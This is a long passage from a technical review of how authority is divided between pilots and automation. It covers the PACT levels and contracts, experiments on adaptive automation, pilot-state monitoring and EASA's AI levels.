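Taylor and colleagues took the names of the four assisted levels from the British Army's categories of support, so that the levels would fit ideas military users already had. Armies use such terms for the relationship between a unit and the forces that help it. For example, an artillery battery in direct support of an infantry battalion stays under its own commander but gives that battalion's requests priority. The terms suit PACT because they describe different amounts of help, all of which leave the supported side in charge of its own operation.

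The comparison is weaker on consent. A battery in direct support normally fires when the battalion asks, whereas software at PACT's Direct Support level acts unless the pilot stops it. The names "In Support" and "Direct Support" also differ by only one word, but software at In Support needs the pilot's approval before it acts. A pilot who confuses the two levels may wait for a request for approval while the software is already acting, or wait for an action that needs approval first. Taylor and colleagues report no test of whether pilots confused them. A cockpit display could reduce the risk by using plain phrases such as "asks first" and "acts unless stopped".

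### What the contract contains

The word "contract" comes from aircrew who fly air defence missions together and agree in advance what each will do. A PACT contract covers one task and specifies its default level, the other permitted levels, and the conditions that trigger a change of level.

An engineer could write the contract as a default level *d*, a set *A* of permitted levels from {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and a list of rules that each pair a condition with a level in *A*. If *A* contains only *d*, the task never changes level. In practice the contract is a set of limits that the pilot approves and the software applies. It is a contract only in a loose sense, because software cannot agree to anything or be held responsible for a breach.

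Taylor and colleagues argue that the pilot keeps authority and executive control under the contract while delegating responsibility for performing the task. By "responsibility" they mean the work itself, since the pilot still answers for the outcome. Their claim about authority needs qualifying, because software at level 5 can release chaff without anyone approving it at the time, and so has authority over that release. The pilot can still grant that authority beforehand, limit it and take it back.

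This arrangement partly answers the pilots who resisted the safety net, because software that takes over under a contract is doing what the pilot arranged. Taylor and colleagues also applied it to disorientation. For a pilot who knows that something is wrong but cannot overcome it, they proposed raising the automatic recovery of the aircraft to level 4, one step short of fully automatic. An unconscious pilot cannot revoke anything, so for that pilot levels 4 and 5 have the same effect. The difference matters when the software misclassifies a pilot who is conscious and busy, because at level 4 that pilot can still stop the recovery.

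Agreeing in advance has drawbacks, however. On the ground the pilot has time to think but does not know exactly what will happen, and in the air the pilot has to remember what the contracts permit. Few people could recall the defaults and triggers for a dozen tasks during a turning fight. The project's interface stored the details of each contract for inspection, which would help on a long flight to the target but hardly at all in the eight seconds after a missile warning.

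### Four ways to set a level

PACT allows four ways of setting a task's level:

1. The pilot's standing preferences supply a default.
2. The pilot selects a level while planning the mission.
3. The pilot changes the level in flight, probably with controls on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or a voice command.
4. The software changes the level under rules that the pilot has agreed beforehand, for example when chaff runs low or when the monitoring system judges that the pilot is overloaded.

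The first three make PACT adaptable, since a human chooses the level. The fourth makes it adaptive, but the pilot has to accept the rules first, a restriction that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did not include in their account of adaptive automation.

A pilot can also set several tasks together as a script or "play". One command might prepare jamming, flares and chaff for an attack, which is more practical than changing three levels separately at low altitude. The levels can depend on the phase of the mission too. In the project's scenario, the plan gave re-routing and the defensive tasks their own levels for the flight home.

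The design also included a display page where the pilot could question or override any change the software made. Taylor and colleagues do not explain what should happen if the condition that triggered the change persists after an override. Without a further rule, the software could change the level back, and the pilot would have to keep overriding it. A designer would need to specify such a rule before anyone could rely on the override as a safeguard.

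### Chaff at level 5, with three permitted alternatives

One contract in the project's demonstration covered releasing chaff. Its default was level 5. Under certain conditions, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. In the notation above, *d* = 5 and *A* = {0, 2, 4, 5}. The control display showed the task in a box with its default level and, beside that, the permitted changes up or down. It marked the unavailable levels in reversed contrast.

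Suppose the aircraft carries 60 cartridges and releases six at a time. After seven bursts it has 18 left, exactly 30%, so the eighth burst still goes out automatically. That leaves 12 cartridges, and the level drops. In the project's scenario it dropped to 4, which means the software announces each of the last two bursts and the pilot can cancel it.

The rule protects the last of the chaff from false warnings. If, again, only one warning in twenty is real and the warnings are independent, the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case, a dispenser that stayed at level 5 would be empty before the first real missile arrived. Under the contract, the first eight bursts can still be wasted, but the pilot has a chance to save the last two. A pilot who is too busy to respond loses no protection, because at level 4 the system still releases the chaff unless the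 pilot stops it.

After a drop to level 2 or 0, by contrast, no chaff goes out unless the pilot releases it. Taylor and colleagues do not specify which conditions should lead to these levels. A pilot might want level 2 when the warnings have become unreliable, and level 0 when the warning system has failed altogether and its advice would only distract.

They also give no reason for the two gaps. Level 1 is easy to rule out, since a pilot with a missile eight seconds away has no time to ask for advice. The absence of level 3 is harder to explain. Perhaps approving a release takes about as long as making one, in which case level 3 would add little to level 2. That would be true of a dispenser with a single button, but less so if the pilot had to choose a pattern first.

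The 30% trigger is a good choice for a first contract. Software can count cartridges reliably, and the number only falls during a flight, so the PACT level cannot switch back and forth. Software cannot estimate the pilot's mental state as reliably, and that estimate can both rise and fall during a flight.

### The demonstration and the trials that followed

DERA gave the Ministry of Defence the final demonstration of the decision support at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. In the scenario, an imaginary jet called FireFox was returning from bombing an airfield. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a test pilot, flew the scenario's events repeatedly and successfully. The designers had set a mission they believed a pilot would fail without such help.

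This was good evidence that the parts worked together, but it does not show that PACT improves a pilot's performance, because Taylor and colleagues report no comparison with an unaided pilot and no figures for errors or reaction times. The system also covered a narrow range of situations. The team had built decision support for defence and re-routing, but still needed experts' help to work out what the software should do when the pilot was incapacitated.

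The government broke up DERA later in 2001, and most of the Cognitive Cockpit team joined a new company, QinetiQ. The company worked on how one person can direct several uncrewed aircraft, a problem that makes the division of authority more pressing. If each aircraft needs approval for each action, four aircraft can easily produce more requests than a pilot can answer. QinetiQ's researchers wrote software agents that organised the aircraft among themselves to carry out the operator's tasks. The operator worked with the agents through an interface that allowed different degrees of autonomy. The researchers evaluated the system with human operators in a detailed simulation, and then flew it.

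The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq* reported a flight trial in which a converted BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. An operator directed it and a group of simulated aircraft in a simulated attack on a moving ground target. QinetiQ then moved the operator into a fast jet. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) reported that a Tornado pilot could fly the jet while directing up to four other aircraft. According to AVweb's *Five Aircraft, One Pilot*, one of the four was a stand-in and three were simulated. The uncrewed aircraft had considerable autonomy in organising themselves, sensing and targeting, but the pilot kept final authority over weapons. AVweb added that the system needed much more development before it could enter service.

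Like PACT, this division of work gives the software a lot of authority in some tasks and very little in others. The trials show that a pilot can manage such a group through a simulated attack. They are weaker evidence for PACT itself, because it is uncertain how closely QinetiQ's interface followed the six levels. Even if it followed them exactly, a flight could succeed more because of the software agents than because of the scale.

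More recently, QinetiQ reported the UK's first jet-to-jet teaming between a crewed aircraft and an autonomous drone. The crewed jet flew from Boscombe Down, in southern England, to the Hebrides, where it took control of a modified Banshee Jet 80 drone. The practical need for a scheme like PACT is therefore at least as great as in 2001.

### UK doctrine and PACT's status today

The Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a joint doctrine note on uncrewed aircraft, illustrates its chapter on technology with a ten-level scale developed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The scale runs from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms. It ranks what an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do, such as planning a new route on board or coordinating with others, but does not show whether a human can veto a particular action. PACT is much better suited to that question, while the American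 scale is more useful for plotting technological progress over several decades, as the doctrine note does.

The note defines autonomy more strictly than either scale does. An autonomous system must understand higher-level intent and be able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The note classes a system that follows rules without a human level of understanding as automated, however complex the rules are. The Ministry of Defence concluded that no uncrewed aircraft then in service or development was autonomous. By the same definition, the chaff dispenser at PACT level 5 is automated, although the Bonner-Taylor framework gives the computer "full" autonomy at that level. The note shares one idea with PACT, advising anyone who calls an aircraft partially automated to list which functions the description covers.

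The Ministry of Defence has since replaced the 2011 doctrine note with *JDP 0-30.2*, and then replaced that with a broader publication on air power, according to its web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

PACT is best regarded as a research scheme, because there is no clear public evidence that any air force uses it on operational aircraft today. A classified programme might use it, and a manufacturer could adopt the same arrangement under another name. A certifier considering PACT would have demonstrations to study but no known service record.

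### PACT and the five questions

PACT attaches a level to a task, or to a group of tasks that the pilot chooses to set together. This makes Centaur's flights on the Gripen E easy to describe. Manoeuvring was at level 5, because the safety pilot could interrupt, and shooting was at level 2, because the agent only cued the pilot.

Both the pilot and the software may change levels in flight. The software can increase its own authority, which would normally concern a certifier, but PACT allows this only when a condition in the contract is met, and only up to a level the contract permits. This largely answers Neelam Naikar's complaint that levels leave out who could do a task.

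The permitted levels and the triggers limit changes of level, which can leave the certifier far fewer combinations to check. Twelve tasks with six levels each have 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations. If every contract permits just two levels, the number falls to 2¹², or 4,096. Engineers could test all of those in simulation, though not in flight.

That saving depends on who writes the contracts. If pilots can agree any contract before each flight, the certifier has to allow for every contract a pilot might choose, and the count is back in the billions. Taylor and colleagues describe the agreed plans as "provably correct", but they offer no proof and no method for producing one. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by giving pilots a menu of contracts that the certifier has already assessed. Pilots would lose some freedom, though probably less than they would under a single fixed level.

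Like the 1978 scale, PACT does not specify what a developer must demonstrate at each level. An assessor can learn from the chaff contract that the software can release chaff without asking, and that it may lose this authority when stocks run low, but not how much harm a wrong release could do.

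## How authority shifts in flight, and what experiments show

A PACT contract sets out which levels a task may take and what can move it from one to another. In flight, something has to trigger the move and the pilot has to learn of it in time to object, and either step can fail. Researchers have tested such changes in simulators since the 1990s, mostly with students, and still disagree about how far the results apply to trained crews.

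### One change of level, step by step

In the Cognitive Cockpit, the Tasking Interface Manager applied the contracts. It compared the mission plan with output from the Situation Assessment Support System, which monitored the aircraft and its surroundings, and the Cognition Monitor, which estimated how well the pilot was coping.

The Cognition Monitor used body signals, including brain activity, heart rate and breathing. It combined them with the state of the aircraft, the pilot's own reports and the pilot's behaviour, such as where the pilot was looking. The context matters because a racing heart may mean something different in a hard turn than in level flight.

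Taylor and colleagues worked through the process on paper by adding an episode of spatial disorientation to their demonstration scenario. A missile has burst close to the FireFox jet, which is now leaking fuel. The software suggests dropping the external tanks and recommends a climb on a new heading, but the pilot does neither. The pilot keeps looking down at the route display while the aircraft loses height. The level for releasing flares, which burn hot to draw heat-seeking missiles away, then changes in five steps:

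1. The modules detect a trigger. The Cognition Monitor finds signs of stress and fixed attention, the Tasking Interface Manager finds that the pilot has not started the recommended tasks, and the Situation Assessment Support System detects the loss of height.
2. The Tasking Interface Manager applies a rule. Before take-off, the pilot agreed that reduced capacity would raise the level for flares.
3. The level rises from 3 to 4, so the software no longer needs approval to release flares.
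4. The display notifies the pilot of the change, and a separate page lists the new levels.
5. The pilot accepts the change or reverses it. In the scenario the pilot asks for the reason, and the display answers "Reduced pilot capacity".

The same episode changes the levels of four other tasks:

| Task | Level before | Level after | What the software may now do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight-control advice | 1 | 2 | Tell the pilot to check altitude without waiting for a question |
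| Avoiding the ground | 2 | 3 | Steer away from the ground if the pilot approves |
| Electronic countermeasures, such as jamming | 3 | 4 | Act unless the pilot stops it |
| Evasive manoeuvres | 3 | 2 | Only advise |

Evasive manoeuvres move to a lower level of automation because the aircraft is short of fuel. That may save fuel, but a pilot whom the software has just rated as struggling must now fly any evasive turn by hand.

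The pilot can object to a single action, such as one flare release, or to a change of level, such as the move to level 4. The decision about the level is more important because it affects every release that follows, but it comes when the pilot seems least able to make it.

### The mechanism in symbols

A few symbols make it easier to compare this mechanism with other schemes. For any one task:

- *L*(*t*) is the task's level at time *t*. In PACT it is a whole number from 0 to 5.
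- *d* and *A* are, as before, the default level and the set of levels that the contract allows. The task starts at its default, so *L*(0) = *d*.
- *R* is the set of rules for changing level. Each rule has the form (*a*, *c*, *b*, *w*), meaning that if the task is at level *a* and condition *c* is true, *w* may move it to level *b*. Here *w* is either P, for the pilot, or S, for the software, and both *a* and *b* must belong to *A*.
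- *v* is the veto window, the number of seconds between the software's announcement of an action and the action itself.

The contract consists of *d*, *A* and *R*. The level changes only when someone or something applies a rule. With *n* tasks, the list *L*₁(*t*), …, *L*ₙ(*t*) describes who holds what authority in the cockpit at time *t*.

One rule in the chaff contract is (5, less than 30% of the chaff remains, 4, S). The rule for flares is (3, reduced pilot capacity, 4, S). A system is adaptable if every rule has *w* = P, and adaptive if at least one has *w* = S. The level is fixed if *R* is empty. The highest number in *A* is the most authority the software can hold over that task.

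Written this way, a contract is easier to check for gaps. Flares, for example, need a second rule that moves them out of level 4 once the pilot has recovered, which doesn't happen before the scenario ends. Two rules can also conflict. For more serious disorientation, Taylor and colleagues propose raising all defensive tasks, including evasive manoeuvres, to level 4, but a fuel shortage lowers evasive manoeuvres to level 2. The contract has to specify which rule takes priority if both conditions hold.

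### A wrong estimate of the pilot's state

A module can count chaff cartridges but can only infer that a pilot is overloaded. That inference is still difficult because, as Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, the same body signals may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because pilots spend most of a flight not overloaded. Suppose a monitor checks once a minute for 90 minutes whether the pilot is overloaded, and the pilot is overloaded in three of those minutes. The monitor detects 90% of overloaded minutes and wrongly reports overload in 5% of the others. On average it gives 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 correct alarms and 87 × 0.05 = 4.35 false ones. About 62% of its alarms are therefore false, although it is right in about 95% of the minutes.

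Suppose the monitor instead takes two readings a minute, 30 seconds apart, and gives an alarm only if both show overload. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall to 87 × 0.05², or about 0.2 per flight, while correct alarms fall only to 3 × 0.9², or about 2.4. But the errors may not be independent, since a loose sensor could spoil both readings. Vogl similarly notes that combined sensors may agree only because the same disturbance affected them all. Waiting 30 seconds for a second reading also takes too long when a missile is eight seconds away.

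Body signals are least useful for detecting the most dangerous kind of disorientation, in which the pilot does not know that anything is wrong. Taylor and colleagues expected such a pilot to have a normal, relaxed pulse and brain activity, so the software would have to rely mainly on unexpected drift in the aircraft's height or attitude. A pilot who knows about the problem and is fighting it gives much clearer signals but needs the warning less.

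### Rapid switching, missed changes and short vetoes

An estimate that hovers around a threshold can make the level jump back and forth. For example, software might rate workload from 0 to 100 every two seconds, raising a task's level when the rating exceeds 80 and lowering it when the rating falls back. Ratings of 78, 82, 79, 83, 77 and 81 would then change the level five times in ten seconds. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, warn that body signals are especially prone to this because they can rise and fall quickly.

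Switching tasks between human and machine can harm performance. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (2013) concluded that excessively short periods of automation disrupt people who are doing several tasks at once. O'Hara and Higgins also describe an experiment by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) in which students supervised simulated ground vehicles. Switching harmed performance when the students were already busy, which is when a designer would want the automation to help.

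A common engineering remedy is to use two thresholds. If the level rises when a rating goes above 80 and returns only when a rating falls below 60, the same six ratings cause one change instead of five. The pilot may then wait longer to get the task back, which is reasonable for flares but a greater drawback for control of the aircraft.

The pilot may also miss the change. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor automation's mode changes poorly and are often unaware of them. The Cognitive Cockpit could present messages at five degrees of prominence, from background information to compelling warnings with sound. But in the disorientation scenario, it has five changes of level to report to a pilot whose attention has already narrowed. Five compelling warnings could overwhelm the pilot, who could easily miss five discreet ones. Changing the levels of the defensive tasks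 as a group and announcing the change in one message would probably work better.

Level 4 creates another problem when the system switches to it because the pilot is overloaded. Suppose a fresh pilot needs two seconds to read an announcement, doubt it and cancel the action, while an overloaded pilot needs four. If the veto window *v* is 3 seconds, only the fresh pilot has time to cancel. For the overloaded pilot, level 4 works like level 5, even though the display still shows a cancel button.

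Lengthening *v* would help on a quiet flight home, but not when a missile is eight seconds away and the chaff needs time to spread. A designer could instead let the pilot veto automatic releases before an attack, when there is still time to think. For example, the pilot could block them for the next minute while a friendly aircraft is close.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

These failures matter more because experiments have often found that people cannot easily take over when automation breaks down. Endsley and Kaber tested their own ten levels of automation with 30 people on a simulated control task, making the automation fail several times. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, while the automation worked, people gained most when it carried out actions for them. After a failure, people recovered less well if it had been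 carrying out actions for them.

Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), but improved performance only slightly. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than when either did so alone, so sharing a task is not necessarily a safe compromise.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with the ranking of results. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed, and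 −0.29 for situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this pattern to a tree that falls harder the taller it is.

The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlations in these six were +0.68 during normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only half of the 18 experiments tested a breakdown, so the second correlation is based on very few of them. If it holds for pilots, requiring the pilot's consent may not prevent the problem. Even at PACT level 2 the software recommends an action, and a pilot who follows its recommendations for an hour may be slow to choose without them.

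Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation instead of falling, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear. In an earlier reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not carry over to them.

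Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. The fault was a plant valve that failed to close, and the computerised procedures supporting the crews kept working. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The study had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved.

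The objection about the failure is the strongest, but the nuclear result is still relevant to a cockpit. When the aircraft has a fault, such as a fuel leak, a working assistant may well help the pilot manage it. The nuclear experiment provides little reassurance about cases where the assistant itself fails, such as by mistaking a friendly radar for a missile. A certifier would need evidence for both kinds of failure.

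Other results are more favourable to high automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in a complex control setting fell as automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions. At the highest level of automation, performance also varied least between participants. But they concluded that a middle level could provide much of the benefit at a potentially lower cost.

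The experiment closest to air combat supports leaving weapon release to the pilot. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots on a targeting task with no, partial or full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The result favours the arrangement in the Centaur flights, where the agent cued a shot and the pilot fired, although a study of 12 pilots is too small to be conclusive.

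### Who should make the change?

A fixed level can be wrong for part of a journey, even in a car. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared two fixed settings for how strongly a car responds to its steering wheel. The more responsive setting made straight roads harder to drive but helped in curves. A setting that changes with conditions could therefore outperform both, if the driver or the vehicle changes it at the right time.

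Experiments on adaptive automation often compare it with no automation at all, which makes its benefits hard to interpret. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007) in which people controlled four simulated drones. Giving them help when physiological signals showed high workload improved performance by 50%. But the comparison group had no help, so the gain may have come from the help itself rather than its timing.

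Sebok and colleagues (2003) designed a better test, which O'Hara and Higgins also report. Students did a simulated target-tracking task, and one group received automated help when their brain signals showed rising workload. A second group got help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random times. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two. This is fairly good evidence that the timing of help matters, at least for a simple task.

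Performance can serve as a trigger instead of body signals. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), students supervised simulated air and ground vehicles. Automated target recognition was absent, always on, or switched on only when a student's ability to detect changes fell too low. Students detected changes best and reported the lowest workload when target recognition came on only as needed. But their situation awareness was no better than with permanent automation. Performance is also a late trigger in combat, where the first sign of poor performance may be a missile the pilot failed to notice.

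The type of task also matters. In a simulated air traffic control task, Kaber and colleagues (2005) switched automation on when students fell behind on a second task, a sign that they were busy. The automation helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than with analysing information and making decisions. Handing over a flare release in mid-flight may therefore be easier than handing over the choice of route, because the pilot has less reasoning to catch up on afterwards.

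In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), Bailey, Scerbo and their colleagues gave participants a monitoring task, a resource-management task and a tracking task that could switch between manual and automatic. In one experiment the participants' brain signals controlled the switching, and in the other the participants did it themselves. Participants who controlled the switching themselves managed resources worse, reported more workload and were less aware of the gauge settings than those with the brain-based system.

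One reason may be that choosing when to automate is itself a task. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes leave helpful automation off because switching it on takes effort when they are already busy. A control on the stick might reduce that effort, but the pilot would still have to decide to use it.

Yet human control can have benefits that a workload score does not measure. In a four-hour simulation of a highly automated process, people who controlled changes in the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident than people whose automation changed by itself. None of the arrangements clearly produced better performance. Confidence and active management could matter in a cockpit, where the pilot may have to take back several tasks without warning.

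As a compromise, the software can suggest a change and the pilot can approve it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* set out to compare suggestions with changes that the computer imposed. The hypothesis was that imposed changes would suit analysis and decision-making, while partial human control would suit gathering information and carrying out actions. This is plausible for a calm operator, but approving suggestions adds work for a pilot who is already overloaded.

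### From monitoring a pilot to acting on the result

Sensors have improved since the Cognitive Cockpit, but a more accurate reading does not show that changing authority will help. Vogl, of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, separates claims that designers often treat as one, each of which needs its own evidence. A sensor may measure the pulse accurately without showing that the pilot is overloaded. An overloaded pilot may still fly well for the next minute. Even if the pilot is about to make a mistake, the intervention may make things worse.

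Research from 2025 and 2026 supports his caution about the early steps. Vogl cites a 2025 study that predicted changes in people's trust in automation from body signals and behaviour, but with limited ability to generalise across participants. A monitor that works well for one pilot may therefore misread another. He also cites a 2026 review which found that workload, fatigue and stress produce overlapping signals in the brain and eyes.

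When software lacks the evidence to diagnose a pilot's psychological state, Vogl would have it predict a specific operational problem instead. In a hypothetical example, a pilot flies an instrument approach in a simulator. The pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow and the aircraft begins to wander from its path. The software cannot tell fatigue from overload, but it predicts that the aircraft will stray too far to one side within 30 seconds. In response, it only postpones a minor reminder on the pilot's electronic documents, because nobody has shown that taking control would help.

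This is much more restrained than the Cognitive Cockpit, which raised flares and jamming to level 4 based on an estimate that the pilot's capacity was reduced. Vogl would probably accept such a rule only after trials showed that it improved outcomes for pilots in that condition. He calls for experiments that compare adaptive changes with fixed automation and with deliberate inaction, and that count both false alarms and missed chances to help. Little public evidence of this kind exists for combat cockpits, and Vogl's own framework is not based on an experiment.

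### The incapacitated pilot

The case for letting software raise its own authority is strongest when nobody else can act. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan (2012), whose argument O'Hara and Higgins summarise, observed that even a person who understands the situation may have no time to respond, or may respond wrongly. They thought people would more readily accept a machine that does what they cannot do or have failed to do than one that prevents them from doing what they want.

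A driving experiment by Makoto Itoh and Inagaki (2014) illustrates the difference. Skilled drivers in a simulator began lane changes that could cause a collision. One system warned them, another stiffened the steering wheel, and a third took over the steering. The third was the most effective, but drivers rated it as less acceptable than the other two. They had good reason to dislike it, since a justified override and a mistaken one feel the same to the driver at first.

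Software might also act on what the pilot already intends to do. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes research that used brain signals to detect a person's intention to move, so that automation could act sooner in an emergency such as an imminent collision with the ground. If the detection is reliable, this could save time while preserving the pilot's choice. It would not help an unconscious pilot, who has no intention to detect, and a disoriented pilot may intend the wrong turn.

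Under PACT, the pilot gives consent before take-off. The pilot consents to a rule that applies when they are incapacitated, but the software applies it whenever they appear to be. The gap between actual and detected conditions is tiny for chaff, because the cartridge count is almost certainly correct. It can be large for a pilot's mental state, and a pilot who agreed to be helped during a blackout did not necessarily agree to be helped during a hard turn that resembles one.

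Ground-collision avoidance largely closes this gap by using the aircraft's path as the condition. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not pulled up, the software does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The path is therefore a much safer basis for a rule with *w* = S than an estimate of the pilot's state. It does not cover every case, because a blackout at high altitude may leave the aircraft clear of the ground but exposed to enemy fire.

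Taylor and colleagues worried that taking control from disoriented pilots who could still respond would lose the benefit of their tactical judgement and delay their recovery of control. For a pilot unaware of the disorientation, they therefore raised ground avoidance only to level 3, where the software needs approval to act. That seems too low, because a pilot who does not know that the aircraft is descending may ignore the request, and the software would then not recover the aircraft. Level 4 would protect that pilot and still let an alert one cancel the manoeuvre.

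*Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (Cahill, Callari and colleagues, 2018) describes a virtual crew member for airliners, developed in the European A-PiMod project between 2013 and 2016. It monitors the pilots and the flight, and shifts tasks to automation when the pilots are overloaded. The crew can override its decisions except in certain critical situations, such as incapacitation. The project tested the concept in two rounds of simulator sessions, with eight and then 12 participants, and relied heavily on interviews, observation and questionnaires. This evidence helps show what pilots would accept, but there is too little of it to show how often the software would wrongly judge a crew to be incapacitated.

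The ban on overriding is hard to justify by crew unconsciousness, because an unconscious crew cannot override anything. It affects only people who can still move the controls. Some may be confused, for instance from lack of oxygen, and could fight a recovery that would save them, while others may be healthy and misjudged by the software. A military designer has to decide which group is the greater danger, and a single-seat fighter has no second pilot to judge whether the first is impaired.

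If software can take control from the pilot, there also needs to be a rule for giving it back. If only the software can return control, a mistaken diagnosis can lock out a healthy pilot. If any movement of the stick returns it, a pilot slumped against the stick could end the recovery by accident. Requiring a deliberate action, such as holding down a button for two seconds, would distinguish a healthy pilot from an unconscious one in most cases, though a pilot who is awake but still disoriented could hold the button too.

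## How EASA gives an AI system its level

An EASA AI level stays the same unless the design changes, whereas a PACT level can change several times in one flight. The developer works out the AI level before certification from the most authority the system could ever hold, and the level helps determine how much evidence EASA will expect. EASA's rules do not bind military aircraft, so this method would apply to a combat assistant only if a military authority adopted it.

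EASA set out the method in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements that a regulator writes for design features the ordinary rules do not cover.

### From four functions to one ladder

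EASA acknowledges that its levels derive from the four-function model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Before EASA wrote its levels, Save's team had reworked that model into a taxonomy for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes the taxonomy. The 2000 model had numbered levels only for deciding, so the team wrote a separate set for each function. Gathering information and analysing it have five levels each, deciding has six and acting has eight, and each set also has a manual level zero.

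One of Save's examples is TCAS, the system that orders an airliner's crew to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and follow the order by hand. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot follows it. TCAS picks the manoeuvre in both cases, so the taxonomy's level for deciding stays the same. Only the level for acting rises, from 2 to 6. Save adds that the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre and can take over, so the pilot is not out of the loop.

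The taxonomy also separates automation that supports a person from automation that does the work. EASA credits this distinction to HARVIS, a research project that produced its own taxonomy in 2019, although the SESAR levels already contain it. EASA added its own distinction by dividing automatic functions according to how closely a person oversees them, then arranged the results in a single scale of six levels.

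That last step discards a lot of detail. Counting the manual levels, the SESAR taxonomy allows 6 × 6 × 7 × 9 = 2,268 profiles, while EASA has only six levels. If TCAS used machine learning, the version whose advisories the pilot flies by hand would probably be at EASA's level 1B, and the version whose advisories the autopilot flies would probably be at 2A. A reader given only those two levels could not tell that TCAS makes the same decision in both versions.

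### The six levels

| Level | EASA's name for it | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions directed by the user | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial |
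| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a user as safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically with no user involved | Not applicable |

EASA uses four terms to describe oversight from level 2A upwards. The user of a *directed* system can monitor its tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The user of a *supervised* system can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently, and the user and system keep a shared picture of the situation. EASA concedes that software represents the situation but is not aware of it. The user of a *safeguarded* system oversees the operation and can override selected decisions or actions after an alert, when safety or security requires it. No user can override a *non-supervised* system.

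Software is at level 1B rather than 1A if it helps someone choose between options. Software that predicts another aircraft's path is at 1A, while software that suggests a radio frequency is at 1B, even if the pilot only has to accept or amend the suggestion. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI as a system that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty. This system also seems to belong at 1B, because its maker leaves the decision to the pilot.

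Level 2A begins where the system carries out actions automatically, and EASA's examples show how broad it is. One is an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided on the approach. Another decides to land at decision height, the point at which a crew must either continue to the runway or abandon the approach, though the pilot can overrule it and go around. If the pilot does nothing, the first system waits, but the second lands the aircraft. PACT puts the first at level 3 and the second at level 4, while EASA puts both at 2A. This is the most serious weakness of EASA's scheme for anyone who wants to know what will happen if the pilot does nothing.

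It also makes the word "full" in the table misleading, since the landing system can decide without the pilot's approval. The entry makes more sense as a measure of the user's power to overrule the system. But overruling takes time, and the definitions don't set a minimum time that the user must have to do it.

EASA's account of level 1 is inconsistent too. In its overview, the user carries out every action at that level, but in a later note EASA allows the system to carry out some actions automatically and treats this as irrelevant to the classification. Yet when the pilot makes the decision, only automatic action separates level 2A from 1B. Two assessors could therefore assign different levels to software that carries out a pilot's choice. EASA says a developer in doubt should assume the higher level. This is sensible for safety, though the developer may do extra work on a system that did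 not need it.

At level 2B the system takes over some authority to decide, and it can redistribute tasks with the user as the situation changes. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot on an aircraft with a reduced crew, which shares the pilot's goals and discusses changes of plan in ordinary speech. Level 3A starts where the user can no longer intervene in everything. EASA's example is a person overseeing a fleet of drones who ends one drone's flight after an alert. Issue 02 distinguishes 3A from 3B only by whether there is a user.

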